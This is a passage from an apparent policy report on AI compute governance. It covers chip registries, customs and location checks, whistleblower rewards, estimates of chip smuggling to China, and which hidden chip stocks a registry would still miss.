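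Officials could look for importers whose purchases don't match their registered holdings. A company that had imported $155 million of AI servers, enough to hold about 5,000 chips, but registered only 1,000 chips would have to explain the difference. Customs categories usually group AI servers with other computers, so officials would need the product description or price to identify them. They could also look for purchases of other equipment a large cluster needs, such as network switches, transformers and chillers.

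A purchase record shows who bought the chips but not necessarily where they went. Customs data showed Megaspeed's imports while investigators were still trying to find out whether the chips had stayed in Southeast Asia. A federal indictment now alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times. The company denies wrongdoing.

Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert. A tracker can lead investigators to a site of any size, even a single rack in a rented room, but only if they choose the right shipment, and smugglers who expect trackers can search for them.

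Customs data don't cover chips that stay in the country where the buyer receives them. For the company in Texas, officials would need the seller's invoices, which is another reason for a registry to require reports from sellers as well as buyers.

#### Whistleblower rewards

Running a data centre of any size involves people who know about it, such as the electricians who install the power supply, the technicians who replace broken chips and the accountants who pay for them. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. Whistleblowers can reveal sites too small to show up in power records or satellite images, but only one or two people may know what is in a room with 16 chips, compared with probably dozens for a site with 5,000.

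The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report violations of export controls on AI chips. BIS would give a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the resulting fine. An American company recently paid $140 million after pleading guilty in a case about chip software that reached the Chinese military, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Under the bill, a tip that led to a fine of that size would earn between $14 million and $42 million, which is enough to persuade some employees to risk their careers.

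The proposal isn't among the three export-control bills that The Business Times lists in the House's final defence bill. It would also help find only some unnoticed holders, because the reward comes from a fine for breaking export law. If the Texan company had bought its chips legally, its employees would have no violation to report. To find such holders, a government would first have to require registration and then reward reports of unregistered chips. Whistleblowers are also less likely to come forward in countries where the government runs the secret site, since they could face prison and may have no safe way to collect the money.

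### Why none of these checks identifies a remote user

None of these physical checks identifies a remote user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check that times the chip's reply would give the same result in both cases.

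ByteDance's rental in Norway would have passed every check. Pings would have placed Nscale's 2,304 chips near Glomfjord, inspectors would have found them in their racks, and the electricity bills and customs records would have matched the registry. These checks would have confirmed that a British company had chips in Norway. An Nscale employee could have named the customer, but only by revealing what was already in Nscale's files.

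## What could still stay hidden

If the registry, the records of rented compute and the physical checks all worked as designed, regulators would know who owned or rented nearly every large stock of AI chips in the participating countries. They would still not know who held chips that smugglers had moved elsewhere, and they would miss some chips sold before registration began. Chips from countries outside the scheme, consumer graphics cards and stocks too small to register would also go unrecorded.

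### Diverted chips

A working registry would show that a diverted chip was missing, but not who had it now.

Smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate that Tavenner quoted in October 2026 without naming its source. It probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a middle estimate of 466,000 chips and a 90% range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but only 378,000 actual chips. Epoch AI's total is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were Blackwells, which are faster than H100s.

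Epoch AI's final estimate blends the results of two methods. For the first, it collected public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered schemes, and got about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold in a year, and got about 700,000.

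The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about 25% of it, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If 100,000 chips are known to have reached China, that range implies a total of between 125,000 and a million.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the alleged H100-equivalents, and the evidence in the Megaspeed case is much weaker. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia's audit failed to find about 50,000 of its chips, but that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total would be about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's model already allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

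Other estimates are similar, but some share methods. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for the same year, but it took much of its grey-market model from CNAS, so the agreement between the two adds little evidence.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips. Smuggling may not explain the whole gap, because the two countries may classify some shipments differently.

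Hardly anyone now disputes that AI chips are smuggled. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as quoted in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

The 660,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for 132 holders with 5,000 each, but many of the chips are probably in smaller lots. One grey-market seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. Larger schemes may have supplied larger clusters, but public allegations seldom identify the final users. Location checks on new chips would reduce the flow by exposing diversions sooner, but they wouldn't recover chips already in China, which will remain in use until they fail or become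 too expensive to run.

### Two prosecutions

In the largest case, American prosecutors in March 2026 accused a server maker's co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker of conspiring to divert servers to China. The server maker is widely believed to be Super Micro, a Californian company that prosecutors haven't charged. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and that at least $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. At $31,000 a chip, $510 million is about 16,000 chips, more than three times the search threshold.

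The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The charges against the other two remain allegations. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, but the dollar figure prosecutors have given for what reached China is only about a fifth of that amount.

The value of a smuggling scheme can overstate the number of chips that arrived, as a smaller case in Texas shows. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. That would buy about 5,000 chips, but based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having reached China.

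### Chips sold before registration began

If a census found 99% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would miss 200,000, enough for 40 holders with 5,000 each.

Aarne and Petrie treat stockpiles of older chips as one of the main ways someone could build a large cluster outside the oversight they propose. They add that these stockpiles matter only if regulators want a rule to apply to everyone. A government that wants to check how a few known developers use particular data centres can ignore chips elsewhere.

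The unregistered stock would stop growing once every new chip was registered, and it would slowly wear out. At CNAS's estimated failure rate of 5% a year, about 77% of the chips would still work after five years. Their share of the world's computing power would shrink much faster. If the world's total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a stock that starts at 1% of the total will fall to about 0.15% after two years.

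The chips remain useful for longer than this suggests. The H100 went on sale in 2022, yet its rental price was still rising in early 2026. Five thousand H100s will train a model as quickly in 2030 as they do now, however many chips other people own by then. But owners will probably retire many H100s before they break, because running costs are high: H100s use nearly twice as much electricity as Blackwells for the same computing power.

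Regulators could find more of these chips by letting owners register late without a penalty. Chipmakers could also limit repairs and software updates to registered chips, though that would matter less to an owner with plenty of spares.

### Chips from countries outside the scheme

Huawei's chips would be the main ones missing from an American and Taiwanese registry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* assumed Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even on those assumptions, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

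The falling percentages suggest that Huawei isn't catching up with Nvidia, but even 5% of Nvidia's output is enough to matter in a search for hidden compute. Epoch AI's totals imply that Nvidia sold very roughly 9 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and 5% of that is 450,000, or 90 times the search threshold. If the highest public estimate of Huawei's output is right, the figure would be about 225,000 instead.

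A registry could have covered some of Huawei's supply. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. TSMC could have reported those chips when it made them, but the registry would have listed the front companies as the buyers.

American officials can look for China's largest data centres in satellite images, but they can't list who holds or uses the chips inside. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make up almost half of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. If providers told the truth about their customers, records of rented compute would cover the chips abroad, but not the smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of the total.

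An agreement between China and the United States to declare their chips to each other would do the most to close this gap. Neither government would have to publish its list. Without an agreement, countries that import Huawei's chips could still register them on arrival.

### Why a secret chip factory is unlikely

A government that joined such an agreement but wanted to make undeclared advanced chips would struggle to hide the factory. Aarne and Petrie include secret manufacture among the threats to their scheme, but a leading plant costs more than $10 billion, employs thousands of people, and needs lithography machines from ASML, which knows where it has installed them.

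China's difficulties are good evidence for this view. China has supported its chip industry openly and at great expense, yet the Council on Foreign Relations says that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is stuck with 7-nanometre technology because of controls on the equipment it can buy. A secret factory would have the same problem, and its managers couldn't openly recruit engineers or ask suppliers for help.

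This argument would weaken if China learned to make its own advanced lithography machines. For now, an evader would find it far easier to get existing chips than to make new ones in secret.

### Consumer graphics cards

People buy graphics cards mainly to play games, but the fastest ones can also train and run AI models. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in 2025, does 8-bit calculations at roughly 40% of the H100's speed. Ten million of them would have as much computing power as about 4 million H100s, or a fifth of the total for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. A registry that exempted consumer cards, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, would include none of these cards.

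Most of these cards are in separate homes, so they are unlikely to become a secret cluster. About 12,500 RTX 5090s would match the search threshold of 5,000 H100s and draw around 7 megawatts, as much as the H100s. But they would be considerably worse for training large models, because each has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100, and lacks its fast connections to other chips.

A regulator could leave ordinary buyers, such as gamers, out of the registry and still learn about large purchases by requiring shops and distributors to report anyone who bought more than a few hundred cards. This would probably miss some second-hand sales.

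### Holdings below the threshold

A threshold always leaves some holders out. If a registry required reports only from 1,000 H100-equivalents up, a holder with 900 would not have to report, and 500 such holders would have 450,000 between them. Most would be universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

A holder just below the threshold could still cross a legal limit. Nine hundred H100s running at 40% of full speed would reach 10^25 operations in a little over five months, but would need about four and a half years to reach California's 10^26. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that sites below the proposed thresholds could together matter for large-scale training, at extra cost.

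A lower threshold would shrink this gap but require many more organisations to report. Regulators can reduce that burden by asking small holders for a short annual declaration and requiring detailed reports only from large ones.

### Companies, criminal groups and states

How much these gaps matter depends on who wants to use them. The scales in the table are rough judgements based on cost, chip supply and known cases.

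| Evader | Gaps it could use | Plausible scale in H100-equivalents | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Diverted chips, older chips, holdings below the threshold | Hundreds to several thousand | Cost, and the staff and lenders who know |
| Criminal group | Small holdings, consumer cards, a few diverted chips | Tens to hundreds for its own use | Money and skilled staff |
| State outside the scheme | Its own chips, diverted chips, older chips | Hundreds of thousands | Chip supply and foreign intelligence agencies |

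Few companies have a good reason to hide. Renting is far cheaper than buying for a single project, and a renter would appear only in a confidential record. Buying in secret costs even more, because grey-market prices can be one and a half to two times higher than ordinary ones, according to Epoch AI. The main exception is a company legally barred from buying or renting what it wants. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that describe the developer Moonshot AI renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents.

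A criminal group that wants AI for fraud or hacking can do a lot with a model that is already trained, which may run on a few dozen chips or fewer. It would gain little from training a leading model, and would need to find specialists willing to help. Smuggling rings handle far more chips, but they want to sell them, and each sale adds another buyer who knows about the chips. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe a scheme involving three defendants, several brokers, a shipping company and executives of the firm that placed the orders.

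States have the most options because they can pay any price and keep inspectors out. They may also buy from smugglers. In October 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of a Californian technology company with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. An FBI official said he had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Servers worth that much would contain around 10,000 chips. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for secret projects, much as they already do for nuclear weapons.

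The number of people involved limits all three. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden data centre has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The probability that nobody does so is

0.99^n

where n is the number of people. The secret has a 90% chance of lasting a year with 10 people, 37% with 100 and less than 1% with 500. If a state could frighten people enough to cut the individual risk to 0.1%, even 500 people would keep the secret for a year 61% of the time. In reality the risks aren't independent, because one arrest or one public report can lead others to talk.

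A hidden cluster only has to stay secret until its training run ends, though. The Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment, and prosecutors brought charges in March 2026, about 29 months later. Five thousand H100s could reach California's limit in ten months. If investigators took 29 months to find a hidden cluster of that size, they would be too late to stop the training.

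### Whether the remainder is small enough

Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious people could still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but expect that regulators could still govern the most powerful models, which they consider the most likely source of international security risks. Scher and colleagues would tolerate far less unregistered compute, since their draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European limit.

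The two groups disagree partly about how much compute is dangerous. The next table shows how long hidden stocks of chips of different sizes would take to reach three levels of compute, running at 40% of their full 8-bit speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
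| 5,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 4 hours | 35 hours | 15 days |

If only models trained with more than 10^26 operations are dangerous, regulators can safely ignore a hidden stock of 100 chips and probably one of 1,000. If 10^24 operations are enough to make a model dangerous, even 100 hidden chips are a problem. A stock of 100,000 is worrying at every level in the table, and at present only states seem likely to hide that many.

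How much the gap matters also depends on the purpose of the rules. US export controls are meant to limit China's total computing power, and in Epoch AI's middle estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of that total. The gap is already large for this purpose, and CSET argues that diversion could undermine the controls even though nobody knows its exact volume. A regulator looking for one secret developer can worry less about the same chips if they are scattered among hundreds of small firms.

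Any threshold will become out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. In a little over three years, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25, and 1,000 H100s could do it in five months instead of four years. To keep the same protection, regulators would have to lower a threshold of 5,000 chips to 2,500 after one year and to about 600 after three.

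The chips also become cheaper. Today, 5,000 H100s cost about $155 million. If a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years, both kinds of progress together would cut the cost of an equivalent to about $19 million in two years and less than $7 million in three. Many more companies and some criminal groups could afford that.

Large developers benefit from the same progress and have far more chips, so they should normally reach a dangerous capability well before a hidden holder does. Governments could use that time to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws that the new models can find. This is a good reason to accept some hidden compute when defence is possible, but not when a single misuse could cause a catastrophe that nobody knows how to prevent.

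The case for tolerating small holders below the registration threshold is weakest once a powerful model has been published or stolen. Because the model is already trained, a group with a few dozen chips may be able to run it while staying well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch such groups would mean registering thousands of ordinary businesses, so governments would have to rely mainly on keeping the most dangerous models secure.
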